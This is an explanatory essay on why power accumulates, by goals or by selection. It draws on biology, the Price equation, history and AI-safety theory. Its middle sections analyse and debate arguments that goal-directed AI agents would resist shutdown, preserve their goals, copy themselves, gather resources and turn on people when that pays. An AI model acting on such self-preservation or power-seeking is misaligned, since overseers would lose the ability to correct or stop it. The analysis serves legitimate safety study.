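# Why power accumulates: explanation by an agent's goals and explanation by selection

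## What is the difference between seeking power and being selected for it?

Power accumulates when particular people, organisations, states or machines become able to bring about more over time. Historians study this in empires and ruling parties, and economists study it in large firms. Researchers in AI safety study it because an AI system with enough power could do great harm and resist correction. One common explanation is that somebody wanted the power, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Another is that power is selected for. If those who hold or spread power last longer than their rivals and leave more successors, they will make up more and more of the population, whatever they want. If a wish for power drives the growth, changing that wish should stop it, but if selection drives it, others will replace any holder of power who loses interest.

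Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, position or influence over others. A firm with cash has power, and so does an official who must approve every building project. A dam has little power in this sense because it can do little besides hold back water, whereas the money that paid for it could have bought a newspaper or funded an election campaign. This definition doesn't depend on motives, so we can ask of any increase in power whether anyone sought it.

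In an intentional explanation, power grows because of an agent's goals and its beliefs about how to reach them. In a selectional explanation, power grows because the variants that have it survive or are copied at higher rates. A variant is one version among several of something that persists or that others copy, such as a firm, a custom or an AI model. Its fitness is the rate at which it survives and is copied, compared with its rivals.

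Suppose a bakery has grown from one shop to forty in thirty years. On the intentional account, its owner wanted a large company, believed that putting the profits into new shops would produce one, and acted on that belief. The selectional account starts with all the bakeries in the town thirty years ago, perhaps a hundred of them. Some owners took their profits home and others reinvested them, whether because of a father's advice, a quirk of the tax code, or habit. During a run of bad years, the bakeries with old ovens and no reserves closed. Most of the bakeries left today are large and reinvest their profits, even if none of their owners ever wanted a large bakery.

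In the selectional account, owners can have many goals, but none of them needs to be a goal of growing powerful. The two accounts are compatible, because an ambitious owner can also be one of the survivors, but they require different evidence. The intentional account requires evidence that somebody had the relevant goal and belief. The selectional account requires evidence about the history of a population of firms, including the bakeries that closed, so it cannot explain the size of a firm that never had rivals or predecessors.

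### What selection requires

The standard statement of the conditions for selection comes from biology. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Lewontin's 1985 version, reproduced in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, states the third principle more simply, as a resemblance between offspring and their parents. This version applies most easily to firms and customs, where the three conditions become variation, differential fitness and retention, which means that later versions resemble the earlier ones they come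 from.

In the town of bakeries, variation means that some owners reinvest and others do not. Differential fitness means that bakeries without reserves close at a higher rate. Retention means that a bakery that reinvests this year tends to do so next year, and that former employees who open their own shops tend to run them the same way. The explanation fails if any of these is missing. Suppose that owners decided whether to reinvest by tossing a coin every January. Bad years would still close the bakeries that were short of cash, but the survivors would be no more likely to reinvest the next year than the failed bakeries would have been, so the habit would not spread.

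Lewontin pointed out that the argument does not depend on any particular mechanism of inheritance, and he named cultural inheritance among those that would serve. He also noted that it does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, the powerful can come to predominate without taking anything from the weak if they multiply faster.

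The argument doesn't require a mind either. Lewontin described experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who put a single molecule of RNA into a mixture of its chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Some of the copies contained errors, and a few of these replicated faster than the original under particular conditions. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits RNA synthesis, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The mutant therefore had an advantage only in the selection environment that contained the inhibitor. A selection environment is everything that determines which variants survive and multiply. For firms it includes buyers, rivals and laws, and for AI models it also includes tests and training rewards. Similarly, reserves might give a bakery no advantage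 in a town that never had a bad year.

Explanations of this kind are easier to propose than to prove. Lewontin remarked that theories of selection above and below the level of the individual organism went far beyond the direct evidence. The choice of population also needs care, because selection at one level can oppose selection at another. In the mould *Aspergillus*, Lewontin reported, a defective particle displaces the normal one inside the cell, but organisms that carry only the defective particle die. Similarly, a department that is good at capturing budget could spread its practices through a company and weaken the company against its competitors. Whether selection favours power in that case depends on whether one counts departments or companies.

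### Selection of power and selection for power

The philosopher Elliott Sober added two distinctions in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), and both bear on power. He illustrated one with a child's toy, which *From Toys to Games* describes. The toy contains balls of different sizes and colours and has four platforms, one above the other, with wide holes in the top one and narrower holes in each one below. Shaking the toy sends the smallest balls to the bottom. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because of their size, not their colour.

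Sober speaks here of selection for small size and selection of green balls. He defines both terms in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average, whether or not the trait is the cause.

Suppose the surviving bakeries are the rich ones. If their wealth saved them, because they could sell at a loss until a rival gave up, there was selection for power. If careful management saved them, by keeping waste low and customers loyal, and they grew rich as a result, there was selection for care and only selection of power. The same bakeries could survive in both cases. But if there had been a rich but careless bakery, it would have survived in the first case and closed in the second.

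Sober was answering Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind who thought this distinction had no place in biology. Fodor argued that if two traits always occur together, only a chooser with one of them in mind, or a law of nature about the fitness of traits, could make it true that selection was for one and not the other. There is no chooser, and he thought there were no such laws either. The objection also matters outside biology because, if it succeeded, explaining something by "selection for power" would implicitly explain it by someone's intentions. Sober replied that the causal facts are enough. The shape and width of the holes in the toy determine what it sorts for, and no one needs to have a preference. The reply seems right, and Fodor accepted it in the case of the toy, where he agreed that the answer depends on how the mechanism works.

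Fodor made a stronger point when he observed that big creatures are not generally fitter than small ones, since the world contains vast numbers of both. Sober replied that such generalisations leave out the environment, and that one can get definite results by describing it. Whether power is an advantage also depends on the environment. Wealth and influence help a firm to outlast a price war, but they can also attract regulators and provoke rivals into an alliance. A claim that selection leads to more power is therefore incomplete without a description of the environment in which power is an advantage.

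Sober's other distinction concerns what selection explains. Imagine a school that admits to one classroom only children who pass a reading test. The test explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why Sam, one of the children, can read. The explanation for that lies with Sam's parents and teachers. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, states the claim precisely: selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it has, rather than that same individual having different ones. Philosophers still disagree about this. Bence Nanay criticized the claim, and Helgeson replied that the criticism missed what Sober had said.

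The closures of the bad years explain why the town is full of bakeries that reinvest, but not why the bakery on the corner does. That bakery may well reinvest because its owner is ambitious. An intentional explanation of one firm and a selectional explanation of the town can both be true, and neither refutes the other because they explain different things. Firms differ from Sam, though, in that past selection can also shape an individual firm. A founder who copies the bakeries around her has only the habits of survivors to copy.

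### The Price equation

Sober divides the theory of selection into source laws, which describe what makes a trait fitter in given circumstances, and consequence laws, which describe what follows once fitnesses differ. What makes power an advantage varies from case to case, but the consequences have a common form, which George Price expressed in an equation around 1970. Price meant the equation to cover every kind of selection, including selection outside biology.

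Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Take a population of organisations and give each type a label. Let q be the type's share of the population, z its power, and w the number of successors that each of its members leaves, where an organisation that merely survives counts as its own successor. After one round, the share of all successors that descend from the type is

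q′ = q × w / mean w.

This q′ records descent and not likeness. It is the share of successors that come from organisations of power 2, say, whatever power those successors turn out to have. Let z′ be the average power of a type's successors and Δz the difference z′ − z. The new mean power of the population is the sum of q′ × z′ over all types, and the old mean is the sum of q × z. Subtracting the old from the new and regrouping gives

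change in mean z = sum of (q′ − q) × z + sum of q′ × Δz.

In the first sum the shares change while each type's power stays fixed. In the second, power changes within each line of descent, weighted by the new shares. Putting in the formula for q′ turns this into the usual form:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × Δz) / mean w.

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between number of successors and power across the starting population. It is positive if more powerful organisations tend to leave more successors, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such association. E(w × Δz) is the average change in power between an organisation and its successors, weighted by number of successors. Dividing by mean w converts the counts to relative fitness, because an organisation that leaves two successors increases its share of the population only if the average is below two.

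Suppose half the organisations have power 2 and leave 1.2 successors each on average, while the other half have power 1 and leave 0.8. Each successor has exactly the power of the organisation it came from. Mean power at the start is 1.5 and mean w is 1. The average of w × z is half of 2.4 plus half of 0.8, or 1.6, and subtracting the product of the two means gives a covariance of 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1. Since Δz is zero everywhere, the other term is zero, and mean power rises from 1.5 to 1.6. A direct count gives the same result, since sixty of every hundred successors have power 2 and forty have power 1. The whole increase comes from the more powerful organisations leaving more successors, not from any successor being more powerful than the organisation it came from.

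If every organisation instead leaves exactly one successor and raises its own power by 0.1, successors and power no longer covary, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.1. Mean power again rises from 1.5 to 1.6, but this time without selection. Someone who knew only these averages could not tell the two cases apart.

The two populations would diverge in later rounds. Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the covariance equals the slope of the line that best fits fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. With pure copying, the slope is 0.4 and the variance is 0.25, which gives the gain of 0.1. If strong and weak organisations leave the same numbers of successors as before, the next round starts at sixty to forty, the variance has shrunk to 0.24, and the gain is about 0.092. As the weak organisations disappear, the variance falls to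 zero and mean power approaches 2 but never exceeds it, because copying alone can only change the proportions of what already exists. The population whose members each add 0.1 a round has no such ceiling. For selection to raise power without limit, something must keep supplying variants more powerful than any before them. Undirected variation is enough, with as many steps down as up.

The two terms can also have opposite signs. For example, the success rates could stay at 1.2 and 0.8 while every successor has 0.2 less power than its predecessor, as might happen if inheritors quarrel over each organisation. Selection would add 0.1 to mean power and the losses would subtract 0.2, so the mean would fall from 1.5 to 1.4 even though the more powerful still had the higher success rate.

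Frank reports that Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed the equation as the equivalent of a tautology, and that van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that one must always score one goal more than the opponent. Frank and Gardner agree that it is true by definition and predicts nothing. Gardner replies that a child who has never seen football needs to learn exactly what Cruyff said, and that the equation likewise states what selection is. This defends the equation as a definition, but does not justify calculating a covariance after the event and presenting it as a cause. The 0.1 above means that powerful organisations left more successors, but it does not settle Sober's question of whether they did so because of their power. Even the forecast of a second round required the added assumption that the success rates would stay the same.

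### Copying and wanting

The equation's covariance term measures differences in copying, and its other term measures change within a lineage. Either can occur with or without desire, so the covariance term is not necessarily blind selection and the other term is not necessarily deliberate effort.

Plans can cause differences in copying. A founder who means to dominate a market may open dozens of branches run exactly like the first shop, and a conquering state may install governments modelled on its own. In Andrew Schmookler's parable of neighbouring tribes, one aggressor is enough to spread the ways of power. In such cases the covariance is large because somebody intended it to be. Change within a lineage can be unplanned, as when a landowning family grows rich because a railway happens to be built past its fields.

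| | Somebody intends the growth in power | Nobody intends it |
|---|---|---|
| **Powerful variants leave more successors** | A founder opens copies of the first shop in order to dominate the market | Bakeries that reinvest out of habit outlast the rest |
| **Power rises within a lineage** | An owner enlarges the firm because she wants a larger one | A new railway multiplies the value of a family's land |

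Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows that a trend is poor evidence even for the distinction that the equation does make. He simulated populations of 1,000 singers over twenty generations, in which each newcomer learned from five singers of the previous generation, and measured the complexity of songs by how unpredictable they were. In the first run, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and reproduced what they heard without bias. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they preferred teachers with difficult songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. Average complexity fell along almost the same curve in all three runs, although selection produced the decline in the first, was absent from the second, and opposed the decline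 in the third.

Geneticists can often ignore change within a lineage because cells copy DNA accurately regardless of its content. People copy culture less accurately, and how they change it depends on the content. Nettle lists learning biases, limits of attention and memory, and deliberate strategies among the causes of these changes. He also cites experiments in which each participant retells a story or repeats a rhythm to the next person in a chain. Every participant has exactly one successor, so there can be no selection, yet the material changes in consistent directions. People also rarely copy a constitution or a business plan without editing it, so anyone who explains the growth of powerful institutions by selection should expect the second term, change within lineages, to be sizeable.

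The second term of the Price equation includes both deliberate strategy and plain forgetting, which its usual labels can obscure. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, which applies the equation to online communities, calls this term "stochastic forces", a name that fits forgetting but not a moderator who rewrites the rules to keep control of a forum. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, makes the general point that the split is algebra and acquires a causal meaning only when somebody adds assumptions about what would happen if one factor changed and the others did not. *Beyond formal equivalence* similarly warns that separate terms in a formula do not establish separate processes in the world. Finding out whether anybody wanted the power requires other evidence, such as records of plans or responses to a change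 in incentives.

Sometimes it is unclear what the terms refer to. Frank's version allows a successor to descend from several predecessors, each with a fractional share, which would cover a merger of two firms. But Nettle objects that much cultural influence is mutual, as when two people revise a theory by correspondence, and that in such cases there is no ancestor, descendant or definite fitness. Competing firms that hire each other's managers and imitate each other's products every season are close to such a case. The claim that "the more powerful variant left more successors" may have no exact meaning for them, even where it is roughly accurate.

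### Luck with increasing returns

Power can also accumulate through luck, without a goal or any inherited difference between those who gain it and those who do not. In a passage that Sober quotes, Fodor lists "sheer brute luck" among the ways people get rich, along with greed, lying and friends in high places.

In a small population, powerful organisations may leave more successors by accident, making the covariance in the Price equation positive even though power did not improve their prospects. Gardner describes how to remove this effect by replacing the number of successors an organisation actually left with the number it should have been expected to leave. Unconnected accidents also tend to cancel over many rounds, so this simple kind of luck seldom builds lasting power in a large population.

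Luck with increasing returns is different, because each accident changes the odds of the next. For example, two identical bakeries in a town might start with one customer each. Newcomers arrive one at a time and choose a bakery at random, with chances in proportion to the customers it already has, perhaps because they ask a neighbour. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either bakery, but the second is twice as likely to choose the one the first chose. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The bakeries' shares of customers fluctuate at first and then settle, and every final division is equally likely. In half of such towns, one bakery ends up with more than three quarters of the customers. If the larger bakery's advantage is more than proportional to its size, one bakery eventually gets practically every newcomer. One bakery can therefore dominate even though neither owner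 tried to grow and neither had a better recipe to pass on.

*Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* combines the urn with Price's equation to study how languages change. In the urn model, the mean can be the wrong quantity to track, because the average number of customers per bakery is the same however customers are divided, while their concentration varies from town to town. Price's equation can track concentration too, since z can be any measurement, including the squared difference between each bakery's number of customers and the average.

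This process is hard to distinguish from selection. Once one bakery is ahead, its lead carries over from year to year and improves its prospects, so an observer who starts the record then will find variation, retention and differential fitness. The observer would need the earlier record to see that the lead began with a few newcomers who happened to turn left.

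## Why would an agent with ordinary goals gather power?

The owner of the forty bakeries may simply enjoy running a large company. Or she may care only about good bread, and have worked out that forty shops can pay for their own mill while a single shop has to take whatever flour is on sale. Both explanations are intentional, but in the first she wants power for its own sake and in the second as a means. Somebody could test which is true by offering her excellent flour for life in exchange for the chain, since she would accept if she only wanted good bread.

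The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that people usually value their own survival for itself, and that much of the wealth they gather beyond their needs serves status, friendship and influence. An artificial agent need not want any of these things, so the explanation by goals is strongest when it starts from an agent with an ordinary goal and no interest in power. Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the claim that agents with very different final goals, the things they want for their own sake, would pursue many of the same means.

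### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) had already made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, using a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it can foresee this and prevent it, it has a reason to do so, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Omohundro (2016) later condensed this step in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

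The same reasoning gives the robot a reason to acquire resources. It needs computing power to search for good moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that a system could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing one would matter less. A population of chess robots might then grow by copying, but only because the first robot planned it.

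Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. People have no drive to fill in tax returns, but they do it because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

Bostrom's own version begins with the premise that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent agent might want only to calculate the digits of pi. He then names five things that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology, and having more resources. An agent that still exists next year and still has the same goal will keep working on it. The other three make its efforts more effective. He infers that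 many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help.

An agent with a modest goal may still have a reason to gather power. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. Each check is less useful than the last, but the agent keeps checking as long as it has nothing better to do and gives up nothing to get the resources.

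Whether an agent would gather power depends on what it must give up to do so, and Bostrom attaches several other conditions. An agent with reliable expert advice may gain little from becoming cleverer. Similarly, the larva of the sea squirt has little use for part of its brain once it finds a suitable rock, so it fixes itself there and digests that part. An agent may even change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. And an agent may do better not to pursue resources if they are hard to acquire or if its rivals are of similar strength.

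### What the agent must have

The argument requires an agent with a goal about the future. A robot that cared only about the quality of its next move would have no use for money next year. The agent also needs a model of the world beyond its task. An ordinary chess program searches through board positions, which don't include power cables or bank accounts. However well it plays, it cannot compute that being unplugged would make it lose games.

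The agent must also plan, meaning that it chooses actions by predicting their results. A program can have an accurate model of power cables and still not use it when choosing what to do. Lastly, the agent needs an available action that would increase its power and whose drawbacks it is willing to accept. A prisoner in a locked cell may have the goal, the knowledge and the plan, but still gather no power.

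### How many goals favour power?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They ask which actions are optimal for most possible reward functions.

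Suppose an agent comes to a fork in a road. The left path leads to one final state, and the right path leads to a junction from which the agent can go on to any of three others. The agent stays forever in the final state it enters, and only the value of that state counts. The four values are drawn independently from the same distribution, so, ignoring ties, each state is equally likely to be the best. The best state is therefore on the right path three times in four.

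Counting gives the same figure without probabilities. Any four different values can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest value lands on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Whenever the left path is best, swapping the left-hand state's value with that of any state on the right makes the right path best, so the left path can never be best in more assignments than the right path.

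Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that includes, after we relabel some states, a copy of the options another action leads to. Suppose also that the agent can reach each set only through its own action. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other, which is what they mean by "most". The second condition matters because an agent that could walk back to the fork would lose nothing by trying the left path first.

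They also define the power of a state s as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the values in the example are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the start of the left path has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction on the right has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

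If the lone state on the left is shutdown and there are a thousand final states on the right, shutdown is the best outcome for only one reward function in 1,001. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where running into a ghost ends the game and every other direction keeps thousands of outcomes open. Most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score. The effect depends on the agent caring about the future. If γ is 0 and the rewards of all states come independently from one distribution, an agent at the fork is as likely to prefer the left path as the right.

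The connection between power and optimal action is weaker than the example suggests. In an early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened his claims because one of the relationships he had proved was "a bit tautological", with both sides depending on the same variable. His later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a small environment where the connection fails. One action leads to a state with power 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with power 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

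A road map can produce the same fractions. Suppose a ring road reaches three villages and a direct street reaches two of them slightly sooner. The ring road gives access to more places, but it is the better choice only for drivers going to the third village. Similarly, power that would be useful to have may not be worth a detour for most agents.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem describes optimal behaviour and doesn't refer to desire. An optimal policy could be a table that lists an action for every state. Counting rearrangements also doesn't show which reward functions real systems will have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Their results cover finite environments that the agent can fully observe, though they expect the main conclusions to hold more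 widely. They only conjecture that optimal policies gather resources at the expense of other agents.

Applying the theorem to a trained system therefore takes a further premise. It could be that training brings the system close to optimal behaviour for some reward function, even in situations it never met in training, or that the system itself plans towards goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define such planning as consistently choosing behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clear example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many sequences of actions, scores them using one learned model to predict what will follow and another to estimate the reward, and refines its plan. For systems trained without separate models like these, they called it an open question how much the network plans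 internally in this way. AI agents built on language models now often write out plans before they act, so it is easier to accept that they plan than that they have a stable goal behind the plans.

In an online discussion, Elstner also distinguishes between showing that somebody who picks agents from a certain collection will mostly pick ones that seek power, as the theorems do, and the stronger claim that a given agent is likely to seek it. He adds that work by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna gives the stronger claim some support by extending the theorems towards particular trained agents.

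The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects more broadly in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are connected, whereas Darwinian selection is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. This seems misplaced as an objection to Bostrom's inference, because Bostrom assumes that intelligence brings no particular final goal, and his argument starts with an agent that already has a goal and can plan. But Boudry's doubt does apply to the claim that AI systems will be agents of this kind. A very capable system could conceivably have no lasting goals, and then it would have no goal that power could serve.

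### Is it worth the trouble?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants that an AI would have goals but disputes that it would therefore pursue power. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent must give up, the chance of failure and the alternatives. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology on the way.

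One reply is that gaining power would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so nobody can call the downsides small without assuming something about its desires. That is right about downsides in general, but less persuasive about particular ones. If an agent cares about the number of paperclips and can acquire a factory in a second, the delay matters very little by the agent's own standard.

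Gallow also tests the claim mathematically. He describes a desire as a function that gives every possible world a number, and he assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's desires, so that no world has a higher expected value than any other and we can't infer anything about one world's value from another's. Under these assumptions, given any two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other.

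Gallow finds that with three or more options, a bias can appear towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each have one certain outcome and a third has two equally likely outcomes. If the values of all four outcomes come independently from the same normal distribution, each certain act is best about 35 per cent of the time and the gamble about 30 per cent. The gamble is best less often because its value is an average of two values, which is less often extreme than a single value. Gallow sees no straightforward connection between this bias and power, since keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive might leave more to chance than destroying it.

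For decisions made in stages, Gallow finds two further biases, one towards keeping the same desires and one towards acts that afford more choices later. The second fits the fork in the road, where the right-hand path is better three times in four because the agent gets to choose again. But Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as having resources or power in the ordinary sense, and he finds no bias towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the fear that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. They don't rule out harmful choices either, since by his own result each of three available acts, including a harmful one, has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen.

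Gallow's result depends heavily on what he counts as a possible desire. On his assumptions, how much an agent values a world with 1,000 paperclips is unrelated to how much it values an otherwise identical world with 1,001. Most such desires have no pattern that anyone would recognise as a goal. People train machines for goals with more structure, such as winning games, earning money or proving theorems, and money and computing power help with many of these. The claim of convergence is more plausible for these goals than for Gallow's whole space of desires. But this defence gives up one attraction of the original argument, that it required hardly any knowledge of what the agent wants.

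Bostrom's claim about keeping the same goals faces a separate objection. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. A baker who loses interest in growth on Tuesday makes no mistake by spending her profits on Wednesday. But if she sees the change coming on Monday and still wants more shops, she can treat the shops she would lose as a reason to try to prevent the change. Gallow's bias towards keeping desires suggests that planners will often try to prevent such changes. The objection seems to show that a change of goals can be rational, but not how often an agent will try to avoid one.

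### What the count leaves out

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Agents usually care about several things. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. A third claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, is much stronger than either.

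Thorstad objects to counting reward functions. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. The fork in the road shows why. If we divide the lone state on the left into four rooms, each with a different number of sheep for the agent to count, the best of the seven final states is on the left four times in seven. Thorstad argues that either we could make powerful agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all the dreams as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is weak evidence of whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

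A defender could reply that only differences relevant to the agent's goal should count. For a machine built to run a railway, the many timetables it could run if it stayed on would count, but which sheep it is counting would not. This reply works for the railway machine because it assumes what kind of goal the machine has, and that assumption supports the conclusion more than the theorem does.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one, and listing more crimes he might have committed wouldn't make that more likely. Similarly, we can't tell how likely training is to produce a reward function that favours avoiding shutdown by counting how many such functions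 there are.

This seems correct, and it shifts the dispute to how reliably training instils the intended values. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and GPT-4o refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the objection, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real tools and something to gain. Experiments that give AI systems a chance to resist shutdown are more informative about that.

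### What only a planner would do

These objections don't rule out a conditional explanation. An agent will tend to gather power if it plans, has a goal that more power would serve, and judges the power worth what it must give up to get it. This explanation predicts some things that explanation by selection does not.

An agent that plans can gather power at the first opportunity, by a route nobody has used before, even if it is the only agent of its kind. Suppose the only mill in the bakery town comes up for sale for the first time in a century. A bakery owner who wants better bread, and sees how a mill would help, may buy it within the week. Selection cannot explain the purchase as the spread of a successful habit, because no baker in the town had ever bought a mill and there were no mill-owning bakeries to outlast the rest.

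Bostrom argues that we can predict a superintelligence will pursue means that are useful for its goals, but he expects it to be hard to foresee which actions it will choose to get them. Its behaviour could also change suddenly. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that yields the most digits, and turn on them as soon as it expects more digits from doing so. A habit that spread because it was useful does not depend on expectations in this way, and may persist for some time after it stops being useful.

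A surprising purchase does not prove that the buyer had a plan. The owner might have bought the mill on a whim and been lucky, or she might have picked up older firms' habit of buying any property that the bank will lend against.

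## Can societies and firms gain power without seeking it?

An owner who buys property out of habit can end up with a mill, and the power that comes with it, without having wanted either. In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1984) argued that whole societies have become powerful in a similar way. He imagines several tribes within reach of one another. They could all live in peace if every tribe chose to, but one turns to conquest. It wipes out one neighbour and settles the land. It defeats another and reorganises the survivors to serve it. A third tribe flees to poor, remote country, and the conqueror takes its territory. The others prepare to defend themselves, and because the conqueror's strength comes from better weapons or tighter organisation, they have to acquire something similar.

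A peaceful tribe with a warlike neighbour may therefore be destroyed, be absorbed, flee or imitate the neighbour, and each outcome spreads the ways of power. If the peaceful tribe is destroyed or flees, a warlike tribe takes over its land. If it is absorbed, its people work for the warlike tribe, and if it imitates its neighbour, it becomes more warlike by its own decision. Only one tribe needs to want conquest for this to happen. Schmookler concludes that any tribe can force all the others to care about power, but no tribe can choose peace for the whole group. He defines power as the ability to get one's way against somebody else's will. This is narrower than the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, but a tribe that doubles its land and labour gains both.

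Even the first tribe to expand into its neighbour's land need not love power. Schmookler points out that human populations tend to grow until scarcity limits them, so a society that stops expanding at its neighbour's border has to accept the deaths that scarcity brings. Some societies will take their neighbour's land instead. His theory's only assumptions about human nature are that people can invent new ways of living and are capable of aggression.

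Schmookler compares the process to the darkening of a British moth. When coal dust covered the moths' surroundings, predators spotted the pale ones more easily, and over generations the species became darker. The spread of powerful societies doesn't show that power was their members' main concern, just as the moths' darkening didn't make darkness the purpose of their lives. But Schmookler adds that moths with human intelligence would have looked for ways to darken themselves.

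Tribes that imitate the conqueror do seek power. They want to survive, they see what makes their neighbour dangerous, and they build an army of their own. This is an intentional explanation of the kind that Bostrom and Omohundro gave for artificial agents, in which power is a means to another goal. Schmookler quotes a historian's list of European states that formed out of fear: France of England, Great Britain of Spain, and Germany of France. He also cites Japan, which industrialised so that the Western powers would not take it over. In the terms of the Price equation, destruction changes the proportions of strong and weak societies, while imitation raises power within a line of descent. If every threatened tribe arms in time, the fear of being eliminated makes the whole group more powerful even though no tribe has died.

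Schmookler concedes that a long trend towards more powerful societies does not prove that selection caused it, since many of the same changes also help people get other things they want. Iron, for example, can be made into ploughs as well as swords. He claims that selection for power was a very important force in history, not that it was the only one.

The Mongols are a hard case for Schmookler. They conquered China repeatedly, but China did not become a country of nomadic herders. The conquerors had no experience of administering a large farming society and took over Chinese methods of government. Schmookler answers that real victory means controlling the peace, which the nomads' institutions could not do. This is plausible, but it also shows how the theory could become circular, because if the "ways of power" are whatever lasts, they are bound to last. A fair test needs a measure of power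 taken before anyone knows the outcome.

### How the sovereign state displaced its rivals

Late medieval Europe comes closer to such a test, because different kinds of political organisation competed there and historians have estimates of their revenues and armies. *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt, 1994) describes three of them. Kings in England and France were building sovereign territorial states, in which a single authority ruled up to a definite border. German towns formed leagues, the strongest of which was the Hanseatic League, or Hansa, whose 160 to 200 towns monopolised most of the northern trade. In Italy, two or three hundred independent communes gradually merged into about a dozen city-states. By the middle of the seventeenth century the leagues and city-states had declined, and the territorial state had won.

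Nobody could have predicted this from wealth or soldiers alone. Around 1450, the revenue of Venice and its mainland possessions was 60 per cent higher than that of France and more than double that of England or Spain. By some estimates, Genoa could raise 40,000 men in 1295, while France's standing army in the mid-fifteenth century had about 14,000. Population is a poor predictor too. The Dutch Republic, a leading power of the seventeenth century, had about 1.5 million citizens, as many as Venice.

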